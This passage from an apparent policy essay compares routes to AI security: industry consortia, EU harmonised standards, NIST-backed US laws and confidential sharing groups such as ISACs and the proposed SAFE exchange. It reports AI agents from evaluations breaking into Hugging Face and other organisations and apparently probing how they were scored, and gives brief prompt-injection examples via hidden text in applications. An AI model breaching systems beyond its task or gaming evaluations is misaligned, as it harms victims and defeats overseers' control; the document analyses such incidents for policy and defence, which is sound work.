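OpenSSF has lasted longer than the pledges. It is a permanent membership body, whereas the Core Infrastructure Initiative began as a fund with three-year commitments. OpenSSF was still adding members in November 2026 and had a new guide to finding and fixing flaws with AI, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Welcomes New Members and Expands AI Security Resources*. The maintainers' work has grown too. OpenSSL's team told Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, that it was receiving about 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine, as AI tools made flaws easier to find.

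Companies have responded to this new problem by founding more groups. Poireault counts at least five founded within about two months in 2026, including the Alliance and the Linux Foundation's Akrites, a shared team for handling reports of flaws in important open source software. Akrites' founding members do more than sign up, since they also commit engineers, expertise and money, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). But the groups share many members. Cisco, IBM, Microsoft and NVIDIA belong to both CoSAI and the Alliance. Unless these companies hire more people, an engineer who joins one group's meetings has less time for another's.

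### Whose priorities a consortium follows

Critics of consortia suspect that sponsors set the agenda, and CoSAI's early history gives them some support. Google had already begun to extend SLSA to AI models when that work became part of CoSAI's first workstream. Another workstream set out to write a taxonomy of risks and controls, and Google later contributed its own. The chairs of the board and the steering committee work for Google, Cisco, IBM and Anthropic.

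The charter also leaves out misinformation, false answers and bias, although misinformation ranked near the top of OWASP's incident data for 2026. The exclusion is defensible, since many specialists treat the content of a model's answers as a separate field from security. But it also means the sponsors don't have to agree on common measures against a problem their customers often encounter.

CoSAI can reply that every sponsor has one vote and that it has brought in outsiders. OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, have joined the steering committee. Equal votes stop one sponsor from overruling the rest, but they help less when the sponsors share an interest that users don't. In May 2026 CoSAI published a framework on who is responsible for securing an AI system. Suppliers would generally prefer their customers to carry more of that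 responsibility, and suppliers hold many of the votes that approve CoSAI's documents. Customers therefore have good reason to read the framework closely, though this doesn't show that it is unfair.

Membership also brings good publicity. CoSAI offers sponsors prominent logo placement, help with press releases and the chance to attract "prospects by promoting your use cases". The Alliance invites members to help shape guidance for policymakers, and Weatherford told Tech.eu that NVIDIA wanted to "get in front of this conversation" about new AI laws. Asked whether the Alliance was only symbolic, he conceded that market pressures would make some companies question whether sharing was in their interest, and pointed to the number of participants.

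Publicity can serve as a selective incentive in Olson's sense, because a company that wouldn't pay for a shared framework may pay to be seen supporting one. But a company gets much of this publicity just for joining, even if it does no work. Consortia could reduce this problem by publishing each member's contributions next to its logo.

Sponsors also appear to come and go. CoSAI named Intel as a Premier sponsor in 2024, but Intel was missing from the Premier list by September 2025. Palo Alto Networks was on that list but not on the next one, in February 2026. These lists may be incomplete, so the two companies may not have left or cut their dues. There is stronger evidence that Chainguard withdrew, because it was a founding member in 2024 but no longer appeared among the founding sponsors a year later. CoSAI survived these changes and recruited Meta. Its licences would let others continue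 the work if the coalition closed, but they wouldn't provide the engineers, who would be the hardest part of CoSAI to replace.

Small users have the least influence. The Premier sponsors are technology and security companies, a payments company and an accounting firm, and the best-known users of AI in the Alliance are large financial companies. Expertise and time are bigger barriers than money. A local council could join CoSAI for $1,300 a year, or contribute without joining, but it would need somebody who understood AI security and had time for meetings. CoSAI could pay a few schools, clinics and councils to test its drafts and report what they couldn't follow or afford. One Premier sponsor could fund a small trial from the $20,000 of dues it is allowed to direct.

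## The case for formal standards backed by law

The main argument for formal standards backed by law is that they can protect organisations that may never join a consortium or read its guides. A small clinic or local council, for example, can benefit if the law obliges its suppliers to secure the AI systems they sell. Voluntary guidance mostly reaches organisations that already care about security and have staff to act on it. A legal duty, or a condition in a public contract, also reaches suppliers that would otherwise skip the work, and it stops them from undercutting competitors that do it. In the earlier example of 100 organisations, a rule that bound 40 of them was enough to bring in the other 60.

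Supporters also trust the procedures of formal bodies. CEN and CENELEC, which are writing the standards for the EU's AI law, are made up of national standards bodies from 34 countries. They must publish drafts for public comment, and they normally review each standard within five years. Every member must adopt a finished European standard unchanged as a national standard. A text that 34 countries publish is unlikely to disappear because one contract lapses, a danger CVE faced in April 2025.

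### How a European standard gains legal effect

The EU's AI Act has strict rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess borrowers or form part of medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph lists several kinds of attack that providers must address where appropriate, but the EU leaves the technical details of how to do so to harmonised standards.

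The procedure begins with a formal request from the European Commission, which asked CEN and CENELEC for a set of AI standards in May 2023 and revised the request after the AI Act became law. The two bodies' joint committee on AI, JTC 21, gives each draft to a working group of experts. Commission representatives attend the meetings to keep the work in line with the Act but do not help draft the standards, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

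The draft then goes to a public enquiry, in which national bodies collect comments and vote on it. Anyone from a member country can comment without belonging to a national body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The working group normally revises the draft in response, and the national bodies then hold a Formal Vote on the final text.

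A published standard takes effect under the AI Act only after the Commission has checked that it accurately reflects the law and published a reference to it (the number and title, not the text) in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Article 40 then gives anyone who follows the standard a presumption of conformity with the parts of the Act it covers.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. If it follows the cited standard, authorities must presume that it has met the matching legal requirements unless they can produce evidence that it hasn't. The company may use another method, but then it has to show that the method is good enough, which most companies will probably find more expensive than following the standard.

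One standard, EN 18286 on quality management for AI providers, has completed the whole procedure. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, and Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is at an earlier stage.

| Step | EN 18286, quality management | prEN 18282, cybersecurity |
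|---|---|---|
| Public enquiry | Opened in late 2025 | 15 May to 14 July 2026 |
| Publication | By the end of July 2026 | Target: end of 2026 |
| Reference in the Official Journal | October 2026 | Possible only after publication |
| Part of the Act covered | Article 17 | Article 15(5) |

The public project register of Lithuania's national standards body lists the enquiry as the cybersecurity draft's latest stage. Companies can already use the text to prepare, but it gives them no legal protection yet.

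### What the cybersecurity draft asks for

Under CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *prEN 18282* (2026), a provider identifies the AI system's assets, weaknesses, threats and risks, then chooses protective measures, tests them and documents the results. The draft is organised around the attacks named in Article 15(5). It has separate sections on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. It does the same for poisoned components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

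A standard written to support a law tends to emphasize the same risks as the law, even when practitioners rank those risks differently. Article 15(5) doesn't name prompt injection. The draft defines both the direct and indirect forms, but it covers all threats to generative AI in one undivided section of about a page, while data poisoning gets about two pages in five parts.

The legal duty also covers fewer systems than the general argument suggests. A shop's customer service chatbot usually isn't high-risk, so Article 15 wouldn't apply even if a hidden instruction on a web page made the chatbot leak a conversation. The draft says it can also apply to systems that aren't high-risk, but for those it is voluntary, like OWASP's list.

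### The ETSI and ISO standards

A European standard can also have no link to the AI Act. In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI, which it planned to use as the basis for an international standard. By April, ETSI had turned it into a technical specification with 13 principles and 72 detailed provisions, covering five phases of a system's life, from design to disposal (ETSI (2025)). The provisions include keeping track of models and data, securing suppliers, testing systems before release and disposing of old models safely.

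ETSI upgraded the specification to a full European Standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. National standards bodies approved it by vote, according to ETSI's announcement. The UK thus got its own code adopted across Europe after leaving the EU. The trade association techUK notes in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that the text also builds on guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies.

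The Estonian catalogue entry for ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) lists no directive or regulation that the standard supports. A company that follows the standard therefore gets no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A public buyer could still require the standard in a contract, which would have much the same effect on suppliers as legal backing.

ISO/IEC 27090, the international standard on security threats to AI systems, came out in October 2026. It covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including prompt injection and model theft, according to the page *ISO/IEC 27090* on ISO27001security, an independent site about security standards. The standard describes in about a page how each attack works, what damage it can do and how to detect and limit it. An annex maps the attacks to the stages of a system's life and to the assets they threaten. The page notes that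 the standard largely omits design flaws, bugs and insiders.

ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, so auditors can't certify companies against it. It still has influence through other standards. The draft European cybersecurity standard, for example, adapts its definition of data poisoning from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090.

### Late standards and a postponed law

Formal procedures take time, and ISO/IEC 27090 took about four years. *AI security standard 27090*, a post on the independent site ISO27001security, notes that work started in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. A late harmonised standard can hold up the law it supports, which is more serious than the inconvenience a late guide mainly causes its readers.

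The Commission originally wanted the AI Act standards by April 2025. That month CEN and CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would continue into 2026. According to slides in a Council of the EU working paper, the delay was due to the subject's technical complexity, the time it takes to reach consensus, and the number of experts who had joined without experience of writing standards.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts before sending them to the working groups for final comments. If a draft did well enough in the public enquiry, the two bodies could publish it without a Formal Vote and leave the comments for the next version. Several key people involved objected, according to MLex's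 *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025).

The shortcut weakens one of the best arguments for formal standards. A mistake that an engineer finds during the enquiry may still appear in the published standard, which companies will use to show that they obey the law. Contributors to the OWASP AI Exchange helped review the cybersecurity draft in the summer of 2026, and some of their corrections might have to wait for a second edition. CEN and CENELEC call the measures exceptional and temporary. A slightly flawed standard may well be more useful to companies than none.

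Even with the shortcut, the standards came too late for the Act's timetable. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. In July the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. That law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists the late standards and delays in setting up national supervision among the reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

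Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates. The duties will apply to uses such as recruitment and credit assessment from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. They will apply to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices and lifts, from 2 August 2028, a year later.

The delay also leaves more systems outside the rules altogether. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin generally falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design for years without meeting Article 15.

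The EU has two ways to limit further delay. The Commission can write its own "common specifications" if standards are late or inadequate, although under a recital in the Act (Springlex 2024, an unofficial copy), it should first consider whether technical complexity caused the delay. Lawmakers also set fixed new dates that don't depend on when the standards are ready, so companies can't count on another postponement if the cybersecurity standard is late again.

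### Who can take part and who can read the text

Standards bodies don't usually pay the experts who write their drafts, so an expert needs an employer or client willing to fund several years of meetings. Large technology companies can afford this far more easily than a charity or a small supplier can. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business influence in EU politics, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the 143 JTC 21 members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies. Some of this is unavoidable because much of the expertise is in companies.

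EU rules give trade unions, consumer groups, environmental groups and small businesses a formal role in setting standards. According to slides from CEN-CENELEC (2026), their representatives can read working documents, join working groups as experts and comment at both the enquiry and the Formal Vote. In the technical committees they are only observers, so they can influence the wording but can't vote on it.

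Outsiders have trouble checking how balanced the work is. A complainant told the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, that the agendas, minutes and membership of JTC 21 were not public. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman called these significant issues because harmonised standards are part of EU law. In November she asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). By contrast, OWASP's GenAI project, which has no legal role, publishes its governance rules and names its core team.

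The finished texts have also been hard to get without paying. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on the safety of toys. The Commission refused, partly to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the Commission. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, so there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

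The judgment gives people a way to get a standard from the Commission, but it didn't abolish copyright in standards or make them all free to download. As the Ombudsman notes in the letter, the Court also didn't decide whether the public has a similar right to drafting documents. The judgment is therefore most useful once a standard is finished and cited, when it is too late to influence the text.

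DIN (2026), the German standards body, sells the draft cybersecurity standard from €149.80. A bank can easily afford that, but a small company may need several related standards. National bodies such as DIN and BSI, its British counterpart, also let people read many drafts online for free during the enquiry, which reduces the cost for anyone who knows about the deadline. ETSI's free standards show that a formal body doesn't have to charge readers, though relying on members' fees may make ETSI more dependent on the companies that pay them.

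### Keeping a legal text up to date

Supporters of formal standards say a good standard specifies the outcome and leaves the method open, because one that prescribes a particular defence can become useless when attackers learn to get around it. For example, a standard could require a recruitment company to show through testing that hidden text in a CV can't make its system reveal other applicants' details. That requirement would still make sense after attacks and defences had changed.

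The European cybersecurity draft partly takes this approach. It has a clause on required outcomes, and if a technique isn't reasonably attainable, it lets a provider use another measure as long as the provider justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This flexibility makes compliance harder to judge. Two auditors could disagree about the same justification, and a small company that wanted a clear checklist would have to write its own justification.

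Another reply is to add a living annex, a list of attacks and measures that a committee updates more often than the main requirements. The draft already has an annex, for information only, that gives examples of threats, weaknesses and measures and could serve as one. But the annex is part of the standard, so CEN and CENELEC would have to issue an amendment or a new edition to change it.

A standard could stay current by referring to an outside catalogue such as ATLAS, which MITRE updates monthly. But MITRE could then change what companies had to do under European law without any European body agreeing. The draft has no normative references, so users can apply its requirements without any outside document. This keeps control in Europe but makes updates slower.

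Liaisons with open projects such as the AI Exchange help a committee start with current material, but they do little to keep a published standard up to date.

### How voluntary frameworks gain legal force in the United States

In the United States, contracts and state laws can give NIST's voluntary frameworks legal force. The Defense Department requires contractors that hold certain sensitive information to follow the security requirements in NIST SP 800-171. In May 2025 Raytheon and Nightwing agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle allegations that Raytheon had not met cybersecurity requirements in its defence contracts, including those of SP 800-171. The settlement did not establish liability, but it shows that ignoring a NIST document can be expensive when a contract requires compliance with it.

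US states tend to offer companies a legal advantage instead of imposing a duty. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company sued over a data breach has a defence against some claims if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The law does not require companies to adopt a framework.

Texas applied a similar idea to AI in a law that took effect in January 2026. A company that finds a violation through its own internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. The law mainly prohibits certain harmful uses of AI, such as intentional discrimination, so it gives companies only an indirect reason to improve security.

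The American approach avoids some of Europe's delay. NIST can publish a framework before any legislature has decided how to use it, and a late edition doesn't delay a law that already accepts the previous one. But coverage is uneven. A defence contractor may face detailed obligations while a company that sells recruitment software only to private employers faces few or none, depending on the state.

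The Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile, so a new edition applies without another vote. This keeps the law up to date but gives NIST, and the administration in charge of it, influence over what counts as compliance in Texas. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, on which the profile is based. If NIST made similar changes to the profile, the Texas benchmark would change too. In the EU, companies could not rely on a revised standard for a presumption of conformity until the Commission had reviewed and cited it.

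## The case for confidential sharing groups

The other four views assume that the people who see attacks will publish enough of what they know for somebody to build a framework from it. Supporters of confidential groups think this assumption is wrong for the companies that build the most capable AI models. These companies know about intrusions into their systems, near misses, and gaps in the protection of their model weights, and they have good reasons not to publish any of it. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's permission or safeguards.

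Suppose a developer finds that a contractor's account could have copied its model weights from a storage system that several rivals also use. Publishing the finding would help the rivals but also tell thieves where to look. If the developer tells only the rivals' heads of security, they can check their systems the same day. Once everyone has closed the gap, the group can publish a general lesson, such as a new control on contractors' accounts, without naming the developer.

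Near misses are even less likely to become public, because there is no victim to complain. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that "an agent that probes a boundary and fails never gets published". Krell adds that the usual channels for reporting software flaws don't suit such events, since there is often nothing to patch or assign a number to. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident, but notes that the field had not agreed on a definition by July 2025.

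### How an ISAC works

An information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, is a body whose member organisations exchange threat information in confidence. Most ISACs are non-profits that serve one industry. They spread in the United States after a 1998 presidential directive encouraged each critical sector to set one up. Applicants usually have to show that they belong to the industry, sign a confidentiality agreement and pay an annual fee that rises with their size.

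Suppose a bank finds that hidden text in a loan application made its AI assistant reveal another customer's details. An analyst at the bank sends the ISAC the text, the time of the attack and the address that received the data. If the bank asks to stay anonymous, the ISAC's staff remove anything that would identify it. The staff also compare the report with others, add advice and send it out. Other banks can then search their own loan applications for the same text.

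The sender also attaches a label that limits who may see the report. Most groups use the Traffic Light Protocol, maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
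| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels have no legal force of their own, so a group relies on its membership agreement, the threat of expulsion and members' trust in each other. This limits how large the group can grow. A warning helps more people if more organisations receive it, but a bank will be more reluctant to send an embarrassing report to 5,000 members than to 20.

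### FS-ISAC and Automated Indicator Sharing

FS-ISAC, which serves banks, insurers and other financial companies, has operated since 1999 and has around 5,000 member firms in more than 70 countries. Its members have an unusually strong reason to cooperate, because criminals who succeed against one bank tend to try the same method on the next. In September 2012, attackers whom US prosecutors later linked to Iran began flooding American banks' websites with traffic, a few banks at a time. FS-ISAC raised its threat level, and banks that had already been hit told those that might be next what they had learned about the traffic.

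FS-ISAC was built with government money as well as dues. In 2003, when it still reached only a small part of the industry, the US Treasury agreed to pay $2 million for an upgrade so that it could serve the whole sector. Its long life is good evidence that competitors will keep paying for a confidential group, but weaker evidence that the sharing prevents losses, since outsiders cannot compare members' losses with what they would have lost without it.

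The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme (AIS) has done much worse. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started it in 2016 to pass indicators, such as the address of a malicious server, between computers within minutes, and CISA now runs it. Joining is free, but in June 2018 the news site Nextgov reported that only six organisations outside the federal government were sending anything in, although about 190 were connected.

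The DHS inspector general's 2024 audit, *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information*, found that the number of AIS participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators shared fell by 93%. Most of the lost indicators had come from one federal agency, which stopped contributing because of security concerns. The auditors also criticised CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributors. The figures end in 2022, so they don't show whether AIS has since recovered.

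AIS made sharing easy and fast, but it gave members little reason to contribute and often too little context to act on what they received. FS-ISAC employs analysts who explain threats, and its members have met each other. An AI sharing group would need this kind of help even more, because a transcript of an agent's behaviour takes far longer to interpret than a server's address.

### The 2015 law and its expiry dates

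A company that shares threat information risks being sued by customers whose data it passed on, investigated by a regulator or accused of colluding with competitors. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks in the United States. It protects companies from lawsuits over monitoring their own systems and sharing threat indicators if they follow its rules, such as removing personal information unrelated to the threat. It also exempts this sharing from federal antitrust law and stops regulators from using what companies send the government to take enforcement action against them.

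Congress set the law to expire after ten years and has not agreed on a long-term renewal. It expired during the government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 and has now lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A stopgap spending law keeps it in force until 11 December 2026. The House's version of the annual defence bill would extend it to 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that thirty-five business associations asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep that provision.

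A long renewal is held up in the Senate because Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that it include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State told The IT Nerd that short renewals are counterproductive (*Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, 2026). Sharing agreements may last for years, and the company lawyers who have to approve them can't count on a protection that may expire within weeks.

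The law may also fit AI incidents poorly. Congress wrote it for information about threats to computer systems, such as malicious code and methods of attack. Whether it protects a developer that shares weeks of its own agent's prompts and actions, most of which describe no attack, is less clear.

### What exists for AI

The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest example of the closed group that supporters have in mind. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts at unauthorised access, and model capabilities that could endanger the public. The Forum has published these categories but apparently not the number of reports exchanged, so outsiders can't tell how much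 its members share.

MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative, which began in October 2024, is open to many more organisations because anyone can submit an incident. MITRE passes an anonymised version to a group of trusted recipients. The initiative grew out of the Secure AI project that supports ATLAS, so a confidential report can in principle become a public case study. FS-ISAC was one of the project's partners, which gave reports of AI attacks on banks a possible route into ATLAS. There appears to be no public figure for how many incidents MITRE has received.

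The US government has promised a third channel. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 told DHS to work with the Commerce Department's AI centre and the White House cyber office to set up an AI-ISAC. In *AI Integrity* (2026), Banerjee and Aarne recommend that it carry intelligence both ways between frontier developers and national security agencies. But in February 2026 Andersen of CISA described only an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The AI-ISAC does not seem to have launched by late November.

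A private group has meanwhile taken the name AI-ISAC. Its *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announces a centre in Florida hosted by an association of sharing organisations. The centre has no stated connection to the DHS plan, and a company that wants to report an incident could easily confuse the two.

The IT industry's ISAC doubts that AI needs its own centre, and argues for using existing ones in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. A hospital whose chatbot leaks records mainly needs to warn other hospitals, and the health sector's ISAC already reaches them. Existing groups are less suited to dealing with the theft of model weights, which concerns a handful of companies that mostly compete with each other.

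The government has moved faster on ordinary software. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where AI developers, utilities and banks coordinate fixes for flaws that AI models find. CNN's Hadas Gold (2026) reports in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that the White House declined to name the companies taking part. Gold Eagle reports flaws to software makers through CISA's existing disclosure platform, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. This process suits a flaw that somebody can patch, but not a near miss in which an agent tried to leave its test environment.

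### Security levels for model weights

A closed group also needs a standard for measuring its members' defences. The usual reference is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND list 38 ways to steal a model and define five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A developer at SL1 can stop amateurs, one at SL2 can stop most professional hackers looking for easy targets, and one at SL3 can stop criminal syndicates and malicious insiders. SL4 is meant to withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and SL5 their top-priority operations. The RAND team judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and would require years of work and help from national security agencies. Banerjee and Aarne wrote in 2026 that companies had still only partly implemented the framework.

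The SL5 Task Force, a group of AI and security specialists, is trying to work out what the highest security level would require in practice, so that developers can reach it if they need to. It began publishing draft recommendations in late 2025. Its work suggests that it is sensible to make the requirements public but keep the results of each company's assessment confidential. An attacker gains little from reading that developers should isolate the machines that hold their weights, but would gain a great deal from a list of the developers that haven't done so. The drawback is that customers and governments have to trust the assessor.

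### The SAFE proposal

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), with contributions from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) sets out six principles. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive give most of the detailed terms.

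| Principle | What the draft proposes |
|---|---|
| Confidential reporting | Members report incidents and certain near misses to SAFE within four business days |
| Timely notification | Members tell affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a credible data exposure |
| Learning rather than blame | SAFE looks for failures that recur across incidents |
| Review of the whole system | Reviews cover the model, its safeguards and tools, monitoring, human operators and suppliers |
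| Evidence-based guidance | SAFE publishes controls, tests and detection rules that others can check |
| Independent governance | No vendor or industry segment controls the findings; governments may observe but have no control |

Members would have to report an AI system that enters someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it shouldn't. They would have to report these incidents even if the agent believed it was in a simulation. Members would also keep records of the agent's prompts, actions and permissions as evidence, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and report on repairs within 90 days.

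If it worked, SAFE would do more for shared frameworks than a group that only circulates warnings. A detection rule based on a confidential report could go straight into a scanner, and the anonymised pattern behind it could become an ATLAS entry.

By late November, the Alliance appears to have neither published a final text nor opened an exchange following the request for comments. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined the Alliance by October. According to the Indian news site ETV Bharat (2026), they have been planning their own body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to open around the end of 2026. It is meant to set benchmarks for the three companies' safety promises, so it would not replace SAFE, but it could compete for the same staff.

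### The Hugging Face incident as a test

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, published in August 2026, and press coverage of it allow a fairly exact timeline.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during a security evaluation |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
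| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models had breached three organisations in evaluations dating back to April |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, publish detailed reports |

No public account describes anyone using a shared channel to pass on the news before Hugging Face announced it, though a private warning could have gone unrecorded. The Frontier Model Forum was badly placed to help because OpenAI belonged to it and Hugging Face did not. A closed group of developers can't easily connect a member with a victim outside the group. With a broader exchange, Hugging Face might have been able to send technical details to every large developer on 13 July, and OpenAI might have recognised its own agents a week earlier.

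The incident also counts against the claim that the useful facts will never be published. Within six weeks the public had a detailed account of how the agents behaved, including METR's finding that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them. However, OpenAI could hardly have kept the matter quiet once its victim had spoken. The Anthropic breaches better show what happens when the victim says nothing, and they took up to three months to become public. Developers have often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, from the broadcaster CNA.

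SAFE's deadlines would have made little difference to OpenAI's first announcement. If the deadline is counted from 20 July, a confidential report would have been due on 24 July, three days after OpenAI made the announcement. Deadlines also can't help until a company notices what its agents did. The most useful rule for such cases may be a requirement to check the logs of every evaluation, so that companies find the incidents they need to report.

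### Objections and membership conditions

Members of a sharing group can free ride by taking more than they give, and AIS shows how far this can go. In response, a group can make contributions a condition of membership. The Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, at first required each member to supply 1,000 new malware samples a day, and later scored contributions by their value. A quota would work badly for AI incidents, because a careful developer might have none to report in a given month. It would be better to require members to report every event of the types on an agreed list, and to sign a statement when they had nothing to report. SAFE's list could serve this purpose, though a group would still need a way to detect members that withheld reports.

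Outsiders can't check lessons without seeing the evidence behind them. A group run by developers might blame customers for misconfiguring their agents when the fault lay in the model. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, proposes keeping reports confidential but making lessons public by default, with narrow, reviewable exceptions. He says the company involved shouldn't be the only judge of whether publication is safe. Public-interest bodies such as the OECD could help define the categories without seeing individual reports.

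Accascina's model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which also inspired SAFE. Pilots report mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names. Those who report promptly get limited immunity for unintentional violations. SAFE has no neutral public body to receive reports and no legal safe harbour, so a company could hand over a full record of its agent's actions and later face the same record in court. NVIDIA's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share, but he said this a week after publication, before anyone had to send in a damaging report.

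The aviation system also has a narrower task than SAFE. It gives no protection for accidents or crimes, and a separate public agency investigates accidents. Under a similar system, outside investigators would have handled the Hugging Face intrusion, and confidential reporting would have covered the near misses that came before it. Lawmakers might be more willing to grant immunity for near misses than for breaches that harmed somebody. CNA reported that in November, President Trump's AI task force discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, and ways for operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

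Fees, entry conditions or a lack of staff to read the alerts may shut out small organisations. The ISAC for American state and local governments began charging for membership in 2025 after it lost its federal funding. Some exclusion is deliberate. NVIDIA's Mark Weatherford defended the vetting of the Alliance's applicants by telling Tech.eu that there are companies and countries "you may not want to be part of this". A group can share raw reports with a vetted core and anonymised alerts with everyone else. Existing ISACs could also pass material on. The state and local ISAC is already part of a pilot with OpenAI on using AI for defence, which the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced in September.

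Competition law is a bigger concern for frontier developers than for banks, because there are so few developers and their security secrets are close to their commercial ones. Unlike a warning about a stolen password, a warning that an unreleased model has learned to write working exploits reveals a good deal about a developer's plans and could help competitors time their own releases. US antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns, and the 2015 law added its exemption. Neither covers an agreement to delay a product, and the exemption does not bind European authorities. A group can lower the risk by having security staff attend instead of product managers, keeping a lawyer in the room and routing sensitive reports through a third party that removes names and release dates.

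## What makes organisations adopt a framework, and whether adoption improves security

The five views also disagree about why an organisation would adopt a framework. It might find the framework useful, get it as part of a product it already buys, have to use it under a law or contract, or follow the advice of trusted peers.

AI security frameworks are too new to show what makes organisations adopt a framework or whether adoption improves security. But several older security standards have had ten years or more to spread or stall, and for some of them there is evidence on whether adopters became safer.

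### HTTPS and DNSSEC

When someone types a bank's web address, their computer first looks up the server's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. DNSSEC adds a digital signature to the DNS response, so anyone who checks the signature can tell if an attacker has forged the response. The browser then connects to the server over HTTPS, which encrypts the connection and requires the server to present a certificate, a signed statement that the server belongs to whoever controls the domain name.

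HTTPS had existed for about twenty years before it became normal. Many sites used it only for logins and payments, partly because an administrator had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to renew it. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues certificates, opened to the public in December 2015. It made certificates free and automated most of the work. A program on the website's server requests a certificate and proves that it controls the site, for example by placing a particular file there. The program then installs the certificate and later renews it. Josh Aas and colleagues, who built the service, reported in *Let's Encrypt* (2019) that it had issued 538 million certificates by January 2019.

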